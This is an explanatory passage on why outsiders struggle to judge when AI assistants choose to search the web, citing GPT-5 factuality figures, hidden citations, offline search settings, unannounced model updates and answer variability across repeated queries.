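Vendors can test their assistants on questions that people actually ask. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's testing, includes a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. It compares four models on ChatGPT conversations with web access turned on.

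| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Answers with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than half as many errors as the main version, although both could search. It may have searched at better times, made better use of the results or recalled more facts without searching. The chart doesn't show which explanation is right, because it has no matching results with browsing turned off. Even those results would show only how much search helped, as in the news study, and not how well the model chose when to search.

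### What outsiders cannot see

A researcher who counts links will miss some of an assistant's searches, because an answer without links may still draw on a search. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT answers that use web search "may include citations", so some may not. Its developer guide says that the model often consults more pages than it cites. Anthropic lets developers leave some search results out of the response when Claude has already processed them with code.

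An outdated answer doesn't prove that the assistant skipped a search. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for some organisations in which ChatGPT searches only stored copies of web pages. ChatGPT may not show a separate indicator that the setting is on, and the results don't always include the date of the copy. To the user, an answer based on an old copy would look much like one from memory.

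Products also change without notice. Suzgun and colleagues warn that vendors can update a model's weights, search index or ranking without changing its name. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched. Default instructions can also make a model search more readily, but of the five leading assistants in the news study, researchers can quote published instructions only for Grok and Claude.

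Even an unchanged assistant can give different answers to the same question. Kirsten and colleagues asked five systems 209 yes-or-no questions twice, five minutes apart, using the most repeatable setting available. Between 9% and 27% of the answers changed, for instance from yes to no. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant usually answers a question.

The biggest unknown is what people ask. GPT-4o searched on 0.2% of computer science questions and 40% of shopping questions, so its overall search rate depends almost entirely on the mix. Google's use of AI Overviews varies just as much by type of query. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found one on 17.4% of retail queries, 94.6% of requests for simple explanations and 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries. These figures measure how often an AI answer appears, not how often a model decides to search,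 but they show how misleading an average over test questions can be. Only the vendors know the real mix, and they could measure how well their assistants decide when to search by running paired experiments on a random sample of users' questions.
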